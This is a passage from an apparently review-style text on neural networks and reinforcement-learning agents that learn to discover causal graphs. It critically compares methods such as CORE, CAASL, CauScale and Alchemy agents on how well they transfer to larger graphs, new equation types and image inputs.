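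A policy trained and tested in a simulator of gene activity also did better than random choice on scale-free graphs and with more missing data, although its first few interventions there made the estimate worse. These results show that a policy learned from reward can still work when the graph family changes. These tests are easier than the one with the missing influence of D on E, because this network treats all variables alike, so a link between two particular variables can't be new to it.

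Networks that can only observe have more trouble with new equations. Montagna and colleagues reduced this problem by training their two-variable network on a mixture of equation types. Its error rate on linear and non-linear data fell from about 0.5, which is chance, to about 0.2. The number of training datasets stayed at 15,000, so the improvement came from variety rather than more data. Mixing noise distributions helped in the same way. But training now included every type of equation in the test, so the network had a wider training distribution and had not learned to generalize beyond it.

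*Causal Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of networks trained on many simulated causal systems, connects this result to the now common design principle of making the training systems as diverse as possible. *DAG-FM* (2026), a network that estimates graphs from data, follows a similar approach. It outperformed the other trained networks on a family of graphs, a form of equation and two noise distributions that were all absent from its training.

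## Does the ability carry over to larger graphs?

The training method might still work when researchers repeat it on larger graphs. A stronger claim is that a trained agent can handle graphs larger than any it was trained on. That would be more useful, because scientists study systems of many sizes and training a new agent for each one is expensive. However, most of the evidence from reward-trained agents is about retraining.

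### Six nodes instead of five

In a supplementary experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues trained new agents on graphs with six nodes, one of them hidden. This raised the number of possible graphs from 59,049 to 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. The observational agent again earned the lowest reward, followed by the conditional, interventional and counterfactual agents. The interventional agent also did significantly better than one with random interventions, as it had before.

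If training lasted ten million steps, as in the main experiments, and each copy's steps were counted separately, the agents trained on about 1.7 million episodes and saw at most 12% of the possible graphs. In that case, they could not have relied on memorising individual graphs. If each step instead advanced all 1,024 copies at once, the agents saw each graph more than 100 times on average.

A lookup strategy works as well on six nodes as on five, provided the agent can set each of the five visible nodes once. An agent that picked five times at random would miss the quiz node in 33% of episodes (0.8⁵), compared with 32% in the five-node task. The experiment therefore adds little evidence about whether the agents work out the graph. It also does not test transfer to unseen sizes, since these agents trained on six-node graphs from the start.

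Dasgupta's group could not have tested the five-node agents on six-node graphs without changing the network. The original network takes 17 numbers as input and chooses among eight actions. A fifth visible node adds another value, another quiz marker and two more actions, which makes 21 inputs and ten actions. Each new input needs 768 additional weights and each new action needs 192, all of them untrained. Reserving spare inputs in advance would not help, because their weights would also be untrained.

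### Rewarding the agent for the graph

The 2019 quiz does not require an agent to know which arrows a graph contains. In *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022) instead had their agent draw the graph and rewarded it for accuracy. This makes mistakes easy to count, but the trainer has to know the true graph. The trainer does know it in simulated systems, and the agent no longer needs it after training.

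Their method, Meta-Causal Discovery, gives the agent a current estimate of the graph, which starts as a random graph. With three variables, the agent has 22 actions to choose from at each step:

- Three actions set one of the variables to 5.
- One action draws an ordinary sample without intervening.
- Eighteen actions edit the estimate, by adding, deleting or reversing any of the six possible arrows.

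The network has an LSTM layer, like the 2019 agent's. It receives the variables' values, a marker for the variable the agent has set, the current estimate of the graph and the share of the episode that has passed. After 20 steps, the agent's reward is minus the structural Hamming distance between its estimate and the true graph. For example, if the true graph is X → Y → Z and the agent has drawn X → Y and X → Z, one arrow is missing and one is extra, so the reward is −2. A reversed arrow also lowers the reward by 2, because the researchers count it as one missing arrow and one extra.

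The agent earns a further 0.1 for every intervention, whatever it finds out. Sauter's group added this bonus because it helped training.

They first checked whether the agent could learn to intervene without the bonus. It had to distinguish a fork, Y ← X → Z, from a chain, X → Y → Z. In both graphs, every variable exactly copies its parent, so all three always have the same value unless someone intervenes. Setting X changes Y and Z in both, and setting Z changes no other variable in either. Only setting Y distinguishes the graphs, because Z then changes with Y in the chain but not in the fork.

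The test used the same two graphs as training, and the agent drew the right one every time. In 20 episodes that the researchers inspected, it set Y and then completed the graph that matched the result. Its edits therefore depended on what it had just seen, but it did not have to adapt its choice of intervention, because the most useful experiment was the same for both graphs.

For the main experiment, Sauter and colleagues trained separate agents on three and four variables and held out some graphs for testing. The weights could take any value from −1 to 1, and each variable had its own noise level. They compared the agents with three algorithms that analyse each system from scratch. NOTEARS uses only observations, while DCDI and ENCO can also use interventions. The average distances from the true graph over 50 test systems were:

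| Method | 3 variables | 4 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Causal Discovery | 1.28 | 3.60 |
| NOTEARS | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| DCDI | 2.94 | 4.44 |
| ENCO | 3.18 | 3.74 |
| Random graph | 4.43 | 4.80 |

The agents' errors were significantly lower than those of all three algorithms at both graph sizes, even though the algorithms had thousands of samples and the agents had at most 20. With sample sizes close to the agents', the best of the three algorithms, ENCO, had an average error of 2.40 on three variables. ENCO did better with less data, and the researchers could not explain why, even after asking one of its developers for help.

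These comparisons leave out an important baseline, a graph with no arrows. Its error is the number of arrows in the true graph, which averages 1.92 over all 25 acyclic graphs with three variables and 3.71 over all 543 with four. If the test graphs were typical, the four-variable agent did barely better than predicting no arrows at all. The figure of 4.43 for random three-variable graphs is also suspiciously high. If a random graph's arrows are equally likely to point either way, its average error is at most 1 for each pair of variables, or 3 in total, so the error expected by chance is probably lower than the figure in the table.

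Interventions still made a clear difference. An agent that Sauter's group trained without them had an average error of 2.6 on three variables, about the same as NOTEARS.

The three-variable agent intervened 17 times per episode on average. It chose the first variable 64% of the time and the third 36% of the time, and it never set the second. It had set the second earlier in training, and the researchers suspect it stopped because of the mix of training systems. Leaving out one variable can be efficient, because Eberhardt and colleagues proved that two single-variable experiments are enough to identify any three-variable graph without hidden confounders, given enough data from each. But always leaving out the same variable is a fixed routine, and the bonus rewarded the agent for repeating experiments even when they gave it no new information.

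### From four variables to ten

*CORE* (Sauter, Botteghi and colleagues, 2024), the successor to Meta-Causal Discovery, trains an agent with rewards and lets it intervene and edit its estimate in the same step, with a separate network for each decision. The estimate starts with no arrows. The agent immediately earns 1 point for adding a correct arrow or loses 1 for adding a wrong one, instead of waiting until the end of the episode for feedback. It no longer receives a bonus for intervening.

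The researchers trained a separate agent for each graph size and tested it on graphs it had not seen:

| Variables | Error of an empty graph | Error of CORE | CORE's error as a share of the empty graph's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 28% |
| 4 | 3.80 | 0.54 | 14% |
| 5 | 6.20 | 1.26 | 20% |
| 8 | 5.10 | 2.04 | 40% |
| 10 | 7.00 | 5.16 | 74% |

The researchers also retrained Meta-Causal Discovery on the three smallest sizes. Its errors were 1.85 on three variables, 4.97 on four and 6.18 on five, which is worse than an empty graph on four variables and no better on three and five. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of tuning, and the training on four and five variables reached a 25-hour time limit.

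CORE's systems are easier than the earlier ones because they contain no noise. Every variable is zero until the agent sets one of them to 20, and all weights are between 0.5 and 2, so influences along different paths cannot cancel. One intervention therefore shows exactly which variables are downstream of the one the agent set.

A simple agent could exploit this by drawing an arrow from the variable it set to every variable that responded. In the chain X → Y → Z, it would wrongly add X → Z. This rule would produce an average of 0.24 wrong arrows across all possible three-variable graphs and 0.86 across all possible four-variable graphs. CORE's error of 0.54 on four variables is lower, so it must have distinguished at least some direct influences from indirect ones. The three-variable result doesn't show this, since CORE's error of 0.50 is higher than the rule's average, but that result rests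 on only six test graphs.

By the same reasoning, the result on ten variables is weak. In a linear system without noise, setting each variable once gives enough information to calculate every weight, so ten interventions would identify the whole graph. CORE had about 15 steps, and an average graph had seven arrows to draw. An ideal learner could therefore have made almost no errors, but CORE's error was only about a quarter lower than that of an empty graph. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs with ten variables, and the agent trained on 100,000 of them. It may have needed longer or more varied training, or a different network.

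Choosing its own interventions helped CORE on graphs with four variables. An otherwise identical agent with random interventions had a higher average error, about 2.3. As in the 2019 tasks, some of the difference could come from CORE's interventions covering more variables.

The agents had more trouble with new kinds of equations. When Sauter and colleagues added the product of two parents to the equations, agents trained on linear systems of four or five variables produced graphs about as inaccurate as an empty graph. An agent trained on systems with these products handled both kinds of system with three variables, but training failed with four or five.

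Cooper and Velasquez also test a system with 30 variables, but they train a policy for one particular system and so do not test transfer to a new size. Like the 2019 agent, CORE is tied to one size because its inputs and actions belong to particular variables. The number of possible edits also grows with the square of the number of variables.

### Treating all variables alike

A network can accept graphs of any size if it applies the same weights to every variable. Let x be the data, with one column per variable, and let f(x) be the network's output, with one score per variable. If P shuffles the variables, the network should satisfy

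f(Px) = P f(x)

This property is called permutation equivariance. Swapping the names of A and B swaps the network's scores for them and changes nothing else.

A transformer can use the same trained weights for graphs of different sizes. It stores a summary of each variable as a list of numbers and updates each summary with a weighted average of the others. How much each summary counts in the average depends on what the summaries contain, not on the variables' names or positions. An average can include any number of terms, so a graph with 30 variables needs no more trained weights than one with ten.

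Relabelling symmetry also lets the network reuse experience. Anything it learns from A → B → C automatically applies to B → A → C, whereas the 2019 network had to learn each arrangement of the labels separately. However, a symmetric network cannot learn facts about particular variables, such as that the last one never influences any other.

The symmetry does not guarantee correct answers on graphs of a new size. A larger graph can have longer causal paths and more pairs of variables that might be connected, so the agent has to infer more from a fixed number of samples. Researchers still have to test whether the learned procedure works under these conditions.

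In an early test, *Active Learning of Causal Structures with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amirinezhad, Salehkaleybar and Hashemi, 2020) gave the agent much of the answer in advance, namely which variables are connected and all the arrow directions that observational data can determine. The agent then chose a variable to set, which revealed the direction of every arrow touching that variable. Fixed rules gave any further directions that followed, and the agent's reward was the number of newly directed arrows.

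A symmetric network trained on graphs with 20 and 25 variables performed about as well as three hand-designed methods on graphs with 15 to 70 variables, and ran up to 757 times faster than the quickest of them. On dense graphs, its first two interventions revealed more than those of the other methods. It did worse on sparse graphs, though the gap narrowed as the graphs grew. It was also competitive on most of the five gene networks tested, which had 100 genes each.

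A policy trained by reward can therefore transfer to graphs several times larger. But Amirinezhad and colleagues assumed perfect observational knowledge and perfectly clear experimental results, so their agent never had to infer anything from noisy data.

### From ten variables to thirty

*Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides a more demanding test. Annadani and colleagues trained its policy, Causal Amortized Active Structure Learning (CAASL), only on systems with ten variables. The policy works directly from data and was also robust to new kinds of graph.

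A CAASL episode starts with 50 ordinary samples from a new system, followed by ten interventions. The policy is a symmetric transformer that receives every value so far and a marker for each variable it has set. Its layers alternate between comparing samples and comparing variables. The policy then condenses the samples into a list of 32 numbers for each variable, and a small network turns each list into a decision on whether to set that variable and to what value. Unlike the 2019 agent, CAASL can set several variables at once.

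After each intervention, the pretrained network AVICI estimates the graph, giving a probability for every possible arrow. Let C_t be the expected number of correct entries in AVICI's table of arrows after intervention t. The reward for that intervention is

R_t = C_t − C_{t−1}

The rewards add up to the final number of correct entries minus the number before the first intervention. The researchers include that starting number in the total return, so the return equals the final number of correct entries. An intervention that gives AVICI no new information earns no reward, so the policy can't gain reward by repeating a useless experiment, as it could with a fixed bonus.

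The reward is related to the expected information gain that Coenen and colleagues used to judge people's experiments. If the reward were the log of the probability that AVICI assigns to the true graph, training would maximise a lower bound on the information gained. However, the researchers found that using the number of correct entries as the reward worked better.

CAASL's lead over random interventions on ten variables, about 76 correct entries to 72, is larger than it looks. The formula counts all 100 entries in the table, including the ten for a variable influencing itself. A typical graph in this experiment has about 30 arrows, so a table with no arrows would already have about 70 correct entries. Random interventions improved on that by about two entries and CAASL by about six. CAASL also did better than two hand-designed methods that use the exact equations for the data and re-estimate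 the graph before each intervention.

Both training and testing use AVICI to evaluate the results, so CAASL may have learned partly to choose interventions that help AVICI rather than ones that would help any method. The comparison with random interventions is still fair in one respect, because those are evaluated with AVICI too.

The researchers ran the same trained policy on systems with up to 30 variables. With 20 variables, it did better on average than random interventions throughout the episode. Its relative advantage shrank as the systems grew, but it still did better than random interventions at 30. This is direct evidence that an agent trained by reward can choose useful experiments on graphs three times larger than those in training.

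Some of the decline may come from measuring CAASL's lead as a ratio of returns. Suppose that for every ten variables, CAASL gains six correct entries over an empty table and random choice gains two. With ten variables, an empty table has 70 correct entries, so the returns are 76 and 72, a lead of 5.6%. With 30 variables, about 90 of the 900 entries are arrows, so an empty table has 810 correct entries and the returns are 828 and 816. The lead is only 1.5%, although CAASL still gains three times as many entries as random choice. A shrinking ratio therefore does not by itself show that the policy chooses worse experiments.

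The researchers describe one episode in which a version of the policy trained only on two-variable systems ran on a system with three. It mostly set variables that influence others. At the second step it set the one variable that influences nothing, which reveals little, and it never set that variable again. This looks like a response to evidence, but a single episode can't show how often the policy adapts.

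### A simulator of gene activity

Annadani and colleagues trained a second policy in SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. Its equations are non-linear, and it reproduces the flaws of real measurements, including missing data. The training systems had ten genes, and about 74% of the readings were missing. An intervention switched a gene off completely.

On new systems of the same size, the policy did better than random choice after five interventions. In one test, it also did better when each experiment had a 10% chance of failing to switch off the intended gene or of hitting a different one, even though the policy received no signal when this happened. When the interventions only halved a gene's activity, random choice did almost as well as the policy.

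On systems with more genes than in training, the policy did only about as well as random choice. The researchers suggest that the symmetry helps less when so much of the data is missing. There may also have been less to transfer, since the policy's lead was already small on ten genes. The test cannot show which explanation is right. Transfer to larger graphs worked for linear systems with 30 variables but not in the more realistic simulator.

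Training each policy also took up to 216 hours of GPU time, and the search for good settings brought the total to about 70,000 hours. A trained policy runs in seconds on an ordinary processor, so training one policy for many graph sizes would save a lot of GPU time if the transfer were reliable. CAASL still seems to be the only published agent of this kind that learns from reward, takes raw data as input, and has been tested on graphs larger than those in training.

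### Networks trained on the correct graphs

Much more evidence about graph size comes from networks that, like AVICI, are trained on correct answers to predict graphs. Like the 2019 agents, these networks must infer a new graph without changing their weights, but they do not choose experiments.

One of the first was CSIvA, a transformer that Ke, Chiappa and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (2022). Several of them had also worked on the 2019 study. They trained CSIvA on both observations and interventions, with graphs of 5 to 80 variables. It has a separate encoder for each variable, which turns that variable's values into the network's internal format. A trained network therefore has no encoder for any variable beyond the number it was built for, much like the 2019 agent. AVICI, also from 2022, treats variables symmetrically and accepts data sets of different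 sizes.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CauScale* that AVICI ran out of memory when they tried to train it on graphs with 500 variables. Their own symmetric network, CauScale, compresses the samples as it processes them. They trained it on graphs with 10 to 500 variables and tested it on graphs with 1,000, using data that included interventions on single variables.

CauScale reached a mean average precision of 96.6% on linear systems of that size, where 100% means that the network ranked every true arrow above every false one. The true graphs had about 2,000 arrows, and the estimated graphs differed from them by 230 arrows on average. So a network can learn a procedure that still works on graphs twice as large as any in training, at least if the equations are familiar. However, the test graphs were relatively sparse, with two arrows per variable, while training included graphs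 with up to four.

Larger graphs caused other problems. CauScale never produced a cycle in graphs of up to 500 variables, but with 1,000 variables, 20% of its estimates for linear systems contained at least one. Removing an average of 0.4 arrows per graph was enough to eliminate the cycles. CauScale also starts from a rough table of how strongly the variables are related, and it depended more on this table in larger graphs. When Peng and colleagues calculated the table from 10 samples instead of 500, the average precision over several kinds of equation fell from 81% to 76% with 100 variables, but from 65% to 33% with 1,000.

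CauScale did much worse when the graph size and the equations were both new than when only the size was new. On polynomial equations, which it had not seen in training, its precision was 50% with 100 variables. With 1,000 variables, all of its estimated graphs contained cycles, and they differed from the true graphs by an average of 3,985 arrows, about twice the error of an empty graph.

Hiding a few variables reduced performance less. Peng's group removed between one and 64 of 100 variables from the data, choosing those with the most outgoing arrows because they are likely to be strong confounders. On linear systems, precision among the remaining variables stayed above 97% with up to eight variables hidden. Performance dropped substantially with 64 hidden.

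Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained another network, Arrow, on more than 100 million random systems with 2 to 100 variables. Arrow learns only from observations. It predicts which variables are connected and separately puts all the variables in a causal order. Each connection runs from the earlier variable to the later one, so the graph cannot contain a cycle, whatever its size.

They tested it on simulated data from four published networks, with 100 samples each. The errors below are divided by the error of an empty graph, so a value of 1 means no improvement on drawing nothing:

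| Test network | Variables | Arrow | AVICI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC-NIAB | 44 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| ECOLI70 | 46 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MAGIC-IRRI | 64 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| ARTH150 | 107 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Only the last network is larger than the training graphs, and it has only seven more variables, so this result is little evidence about transfer to much larger graphs. But Arrow did better on it than on two of the smaller networks, which suggests that the number of variables was not the main difficulty. When Thompson and colleagues changed one feature of the random systems at a time, a new family of graphs or type of noise reduced accuracy only slightly. A new form of equation reduced it more, as it did for CauScale and CORE.

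Newer evaluations routinely cover a range of sizes. *CDFM* (2026), for example, tests its network on systems with 10 to 100 variables and 15 families of equations. If the training graphs span the same range, such a test shows only that one network can handle many sizes, not that it can handle graphs larger than those it was trained on.

There is also no general guarantee that the ability carries over to graph sizes outside the training range. The proof for Do-PFN, for example, covers only its training distribution. According to *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025), the theoretical properties of networks that infer a graph directly from data are poorly understood. Its approach trains a network only to estimate how well a candidate graph fits the data, and uses a conventional algorithm to search for the best graph. This keeps the algorithm's guarantees about when it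 can identify the graph, but requires a new search for every system.

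## What happens when the agent is not told what the variables and interventions are?

In the tasks so far, each input is the value of one variable, and each action sets one known variable. A robot with a camera instead receives thousands of pixels, has to work out which objects or properties in them matter, and can affect these only by moving its body.

Mistakes about which variables an action sets lead to mistakes about causes. Suppose there is no arrow between A and B, and an action sets both to 5, but the agent believes it sets only A. The agent sees B rise and infers an arrow A → B with a weight of 1. If the environment then sets only A to −5, as in the 2019 quiz, the agent expects B to be −5, but B averages 0. A lookup strategy fails in the same way, because the remembered reading came from a different intervention.

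### Finding the variables in images

In *Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks*, Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2019) hid the variables but kept the labelled actions. Their agent works in a simulated house where five or seven switches control as many lights, and the wiring varies between environments. It sees the house from above in 32-by-32-pixel images. The lights overlap, so more than one of them can brighten the same patch of floor. The agent then receives an image of a lighting pattern and must press switches until the house matches it.

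The agent does not choose its experiments. In most versions, a fixed routine presses every switch once, and a network compares successive images to estimate which switch controls which light. A second network then uses this estimated graph to reach the goal. During training, the first network learns from the true wiring, and the second imitates a planner that has access to that wiring.

With five switches and 50 training wirings, the agent reached the goal on new wirings in 94% to 100% of trials across four kinds of wiring: one light per switch, several lights per switch, several switches per light, and a master switch that must be on before the others work. When the second network read the whole graph instead of only the part relevant to its next step, success with several lights per switch fell from 95% to 51%.

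The new wirings had much in common with the training wirings. Five switches that each control one light can be wired in only 120 ways, so 50 training wirings cover 42% of them and almost certainly include every pairing of a switch with a light. With 10 training wirings, about a tenth of the pairings would be missing. Nair and colleagues varied the number of training wirings from 10 to 500 and found that their graph network's advantage over simpler designs was largest when there were few. Because no light influences another, the graph is little more than a table of what each switch did. The hard part is reading the images rather than separating direct from indirect influence.

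An agent that, like the 2019 agent, stored the images in an LSTM's memory did much worse than the best method on new wirings. A version trained by reward generally did much worse too, even though it received the exact state of the lights while pursuing the goal. But only the best method was trained on the true graphs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from that training and how much from having an explicit graph.

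Learning from images is harder when objects affect each other. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two simulated worlds to test this. In one, heavier blocks push lighter ones. In the other, changing one object's colour can change the colours of others, according to a causal graph the researchers choose. Networks learned to predict the results of actions from images, and a planner used the predictions to reach a target arrangement.

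The best networks, which had a separate module for each object, scored over 90 out of 100 on predictions ten steps ahead with three blocks, but only about 50 with five. Better predictions did not always lead to better control. Most networks predicted fairly well in the block world but reached the target only slightly more often than random actions did, especially with more blocks. The main prediction tests used the same causal graph as training, so the drop in scores from three blocks to five shows that learning even one graph from images gets much harder as objects are added. These tests provide little evidence about how well the networks would adapt to a new graph.

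### Finding out what an action sets

Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, tested agents on unlabeled interventions. Three variables switch on and off over time. The first comes on at random, the second follows one step later, and the third one step after that. This sequence could come from a chain, in which the second variable turns on the third, or from a delayed fork, in which the first turns on the third directly, two steps later. If something outside the system turns on the second variable alone, the third follows only in the chain.

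Lansdell used reward to train an LSTM to identify which of the two models it was observing. In one version, the variables appeared as blurred pixels in an 8 by 8 image. The agent learned the task in a few thousand trials when a colour marked each outside disturbance or when it caused the disturbances itself. It could still learn when the disturbances were unmarked, but it needed nearly fifty thousand trials to do as well. The second variable rarely comes on without the first, so the agent could learn to treat the second coming on alone as a sign of a disturbance.

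In another task, the agent has to intervene through its own movements. A room of 5 by 5 squares has a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth, and only one button opens the door in each trial. For 20 steps, the agent watches a white box bounce between the buttons. It then has 10 steps to move a grey box to the right button and on to the door, too few to try every button. After about 200,000 trials, the agent succeeded at a high rate. It could not copy the white box, which moves at random and can also move diagonally.

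Pressing a button works the same way in every trial, so the outer loop can store how to do it in the weights. The inner loop only has to remember which of three buttons worked, and all three occur in training. An agent with three memorised routes would therefore succeed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could work out how to set an unfamiliar variable. Lansdell also notes that he did not test whether the agent could divide its surroundings into objects and manipulate them one at a time.

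Sometimes an agent can set a variable only indirectly. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of two on-off variables, X and Y, that swap values after every step. The agent can set only X, but if both are off, it can turn Y on by turning X on and waiting for the swap. The researchers derive a condition for which states an agent can reach by such sequences, and note that some states may be unreachable in practice.

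Their own agent has an easier task, because it knows the variables and can set them directly. What it does not know is when the causal graph changes. Pushing a door opens it only if the door is unlocked, for example, so the arrow from pushing to opening exists in one state and not in the other. The agent sorts the states it encounters into groups and estimates a separate graph for each. It earns a curiosity reward in states where it is unsure about the arrows,

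R = Σᵢⱼ H(pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the estimated probability of an arrow from i to j, and H is largest when that probability is one half. As published, the formula gives the same value for every intervention available in a given state. It can lead the agent to puzzling states, but it can't tell the agent which experiment to do there.

Zhao's group tested the agent in the colour-changing world of the 2021 benchmark, with ten objects and a graph that changed when the first object turned red. In one setting, with noise added to two objects, the agent predicted 63% of outcomes correctly in unfamiliar states. The best earlier method, which also allows the graph to change, reached 58%, and two methods that learn a single fixed graph reached 36% and 38%. The lead over the best earlier method is uncertain because results varied by 10 to 14 points between runs. Removing the curiosity reward or the checks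 by intervention made predictions worse in most settings, but not all. The results therefore support modelling several graphs more strongly than they support this way of exploring.

After an intervention, an agent also has to distinguish the variable it set from those that changed as a result. *MetaCaDI* (Ong, Chikahara and Iwata, 2025) addresses a statistical version of this problem, using data sets rather than an agent that acts. Suppose the graph is X → Y → Z and someone has changed Y. Y and Z then both have unusual values, but only Y departs from its usual equation, because Z still depends on Y in the same way. The method learns one shared graph from many data sets, then looks for variables that depart from their usual equations in a new data set.

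In tests on the gene simulator SERGIO, with 20 genes and 10 samples per new data set, the method ranked a targeted gene above an untargeted one 74% of the time. The four existing methods did little better than the 50% expected by chance. The new method kept a clear lead with only three samples per data set. However, its average precision was 9.4% (100% would mean it ranked every target first), so most of its top guesses were wrong. The method assumes there are no hidden confounders and that someone has already grouped the samples by intervention. An agent could do that grouping by repeating an action, provided the action affects the same variables each time.

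### Alchemy

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a video game in which the effects of actions change from episode to episode. Each stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron to collect the points. Stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a potion can change one or two of these. What the green potion changes, for example, and in which direction, varies between episodes. The agent therefore knows which potion it is using but isn't told which variables that potion changes.

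An episode has ten rounds, each with three stones and twelve potions, and the hidden rules, called the chemistry, stay the same throughout. The 167,424 possible chemistries share some regularities. For example, the red potion always has the opposite effect to the green one. A good player uses the first round to work out the chemistry and the remaining rounds to exploit it.

The researchers tested two strong reinforcement learning agents of the time, IMPALA and V-MPO. They compared these with an ideal observer that keeps track of every chemistry consistent with what it has seen, an oracle that knows the chemistry from the start, and a simple heuristic that dips stones at random until they reach the top value. Average scores per episode were:

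| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA, from images | 140.2 |
| V-MPO, from images | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, from a list of features | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

Having to discover the chemistry lowers the ideal observer's score by only about four points. Yet V-MPO closed only 7% to 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer, after more than four million training episodes with images and a billion with the list.

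The agent scored the same on the list version, which removes both the images and the long sequences of movements, so perception and movement were not the main obstacle. A lack of informative experiments was not the main obstacle either. Wang and colleagues calculated how many chemistries remained possible after the agent's actions, and found that those actions had revealed most of what it needed to know. But the agent used as many potions in the last round as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer. A model that ignores the opposite pairs also fitted the agent's choices better than one that uses them.

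To locate the problem, the researchers gave the agent several kinds of help:

- With the true chemistry as an extra input, the agent came close to the ideal observer in the list version. It could therefore plan well once it knew the rules.
- With the ideal observer's list of remaining possibilities, it did nearly as well and also began to save potions in later rounds.
- In the image version, the same two aids helped much less, unless the agent also received the list of features. Perception became an obstacle once the agent no longer had to infer the chemistry.
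- When the agent had to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present as a side task during training, its score in the list version approached the ideal observer's, with no extra information at test time.

The last result is surprising because the list already contains those features. The network was evidently able to infer the chemistry but had not learned to do so from reward alone. Duan's group had similarly found that a network learned a better procedure for playing slot machines by imitation than by reward. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, and Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because it is about as hard as playing well.

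Later work also identifies training as an obstacle. *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021) describes an agent that learned a simplified list version, and identifies two bottlenecks: inefficient exploration during training and the network's difficulty with choosing an item by its position. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significantly better scores in the list version from an agent that uses a transformer to predict the results of actions and a search to plan ahead with those predictions. Planning helps because the reward for an experiment comes only later, when the agent uses what it has learned.

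### Children and the blicket detector

Psychologists study causal learning in children with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Some machines need one blicket and others need two. A child who has learned that both kinds of machine exist can use that knowledge to investigate a new one. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) turned the task into a test for artificial agents.

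The agents had more help than the children. They received symbols instead of a picture, could put several objects on the machine at once, and saw the result of every action immediately. In a 25-step episode, an agent chose when to stop experimenting and start a quiz on which of three objects were blickets. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one.

When training included every rule, agents with an LSTM learned the task in up to 120,000 episodes. None did well on rules left out of training, although they could still tell whether the machine needed one blicket or two. Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly memorised patterns, but caution that there were only a handful of rules to learn from.

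Leaving a rule out of training can also lead the agent to learn something false. If a machine needs two blickets and there are three objects, the possible pairs are AB, AC and BC. An agent that trains only on AB and AC learns that A is always a blicket, which is false for BC. A network that treated all objects alike could not learn this, so part of the failure may come from the network's design rather than from an inability to reason about causes.

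The comparison with children is loose. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children freely explored a virtual machine. Kosoy and colleagues report that four- to six-year-olds needed only a few demonstrations, but children have years of experience with objects and machines, while the agents started with none. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites the agents' failure on new rules alongside newer blicket tests, which use language models.

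In a separate experiment on exploration, the researchers trained a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded episodes which actions lead to high reward. It scored 0.16 out of 3 when the recordings came from random behaviour. Three well-chosen experiments are enough to distinguish six rules, three for each kind of machine, but random behaviour starts the quiz with a probability of one half at each step, so only one episode in eight contains three or more experiments. When the researchers forced five random experiments before the quiz, the score rose to 2.06, and with fifteen it reached 2.37. Forcing experiments in the same way made the agents trained by reward worse, so a shortage of data was probably not what held them back.

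### Perception, exploration or inference?

Only Alchemy removes the difficulties one at a time in the same task. There, the first obstacle is inferring the hidden rules from results the agent has already seen, and perception matters only after that. The side-task result indicates that this failure comes more from training by reward than from a limit of the network. The blicket agents had no images to interpret either, so their failure on new rules also comes from what they learned to infer, though with so few rules it is hard to conclude more.

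In Nair's house, the experiments are fixed and the causal structure is simple, so the main difficulty is perception, which enough supervised training largely overcame. In the 2021 benchmark, poor control could come from misread images, errors that build up over several predicted steps, or weak planning, and the results do not separate these causes.

Poor exploration clearly caused the decision transformer's low score. The role of exploration is harder to judge elsewhere, because Nair's routine chose the experiments and Lansdell's escape-room agent only watched before it had to act. A more complete test would give an agent images and a body, let it choose its own experiments, and change what its actions affect in every episode. The image version of Alchemy comes closest, but its agents scored well above the random heuristic only with extra inputs or extra training tasks.

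## Do language model agents show the same ability?

A language model can do the same kind of task if someone describes the system in words. It writes an intervention such as do(B = 5), a program adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole record before choosing the next intervention. Its weights stay fixed, so anything it learns about the new system comes from the text of the episode. This resembles the inner loop of the 2019 agents, with the text replacing the recurrent network's memory. The text can also include the model's own notes and describe a graph of any size, whereas the 2019 network had a fixed number of inputs.

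Language models have a very different outer loop. Dasgupta's group drew training graphs from a known distribution and rewarded good quiz answers. Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of which has nothing to do with causal graphs, though some of it describes experiments. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper come from interventions even if the reader performed none, so a model could learn from text how to experiment. Developers usually train their models further by reward on other tasks, so outsiders can't easily tell which causal structures are new to a model. Some researchers therefore test models on random systems with meaningless variable names, so that remembered facts can't help.

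### An early test in 2023

Lampinen's group tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. In each episode of the game, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determines the reward, and the model isn't told which. The model first does three experiments. In each, it sees three identical objects, changes one feature of one object, and learns whether choosing that object earns a reward. The object earns a reward only if the changed feature is the one that determines it. In the final trial, each of three objects is unique in a different feature, and the model has to pick the one that is unique in the feature that determines the reward.

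The prompt contained four example episodes played by an expert. Only two of the three features mattered in these examples, while the third mattered in the test. Chinchilla could handle the new feature only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable when they included both.

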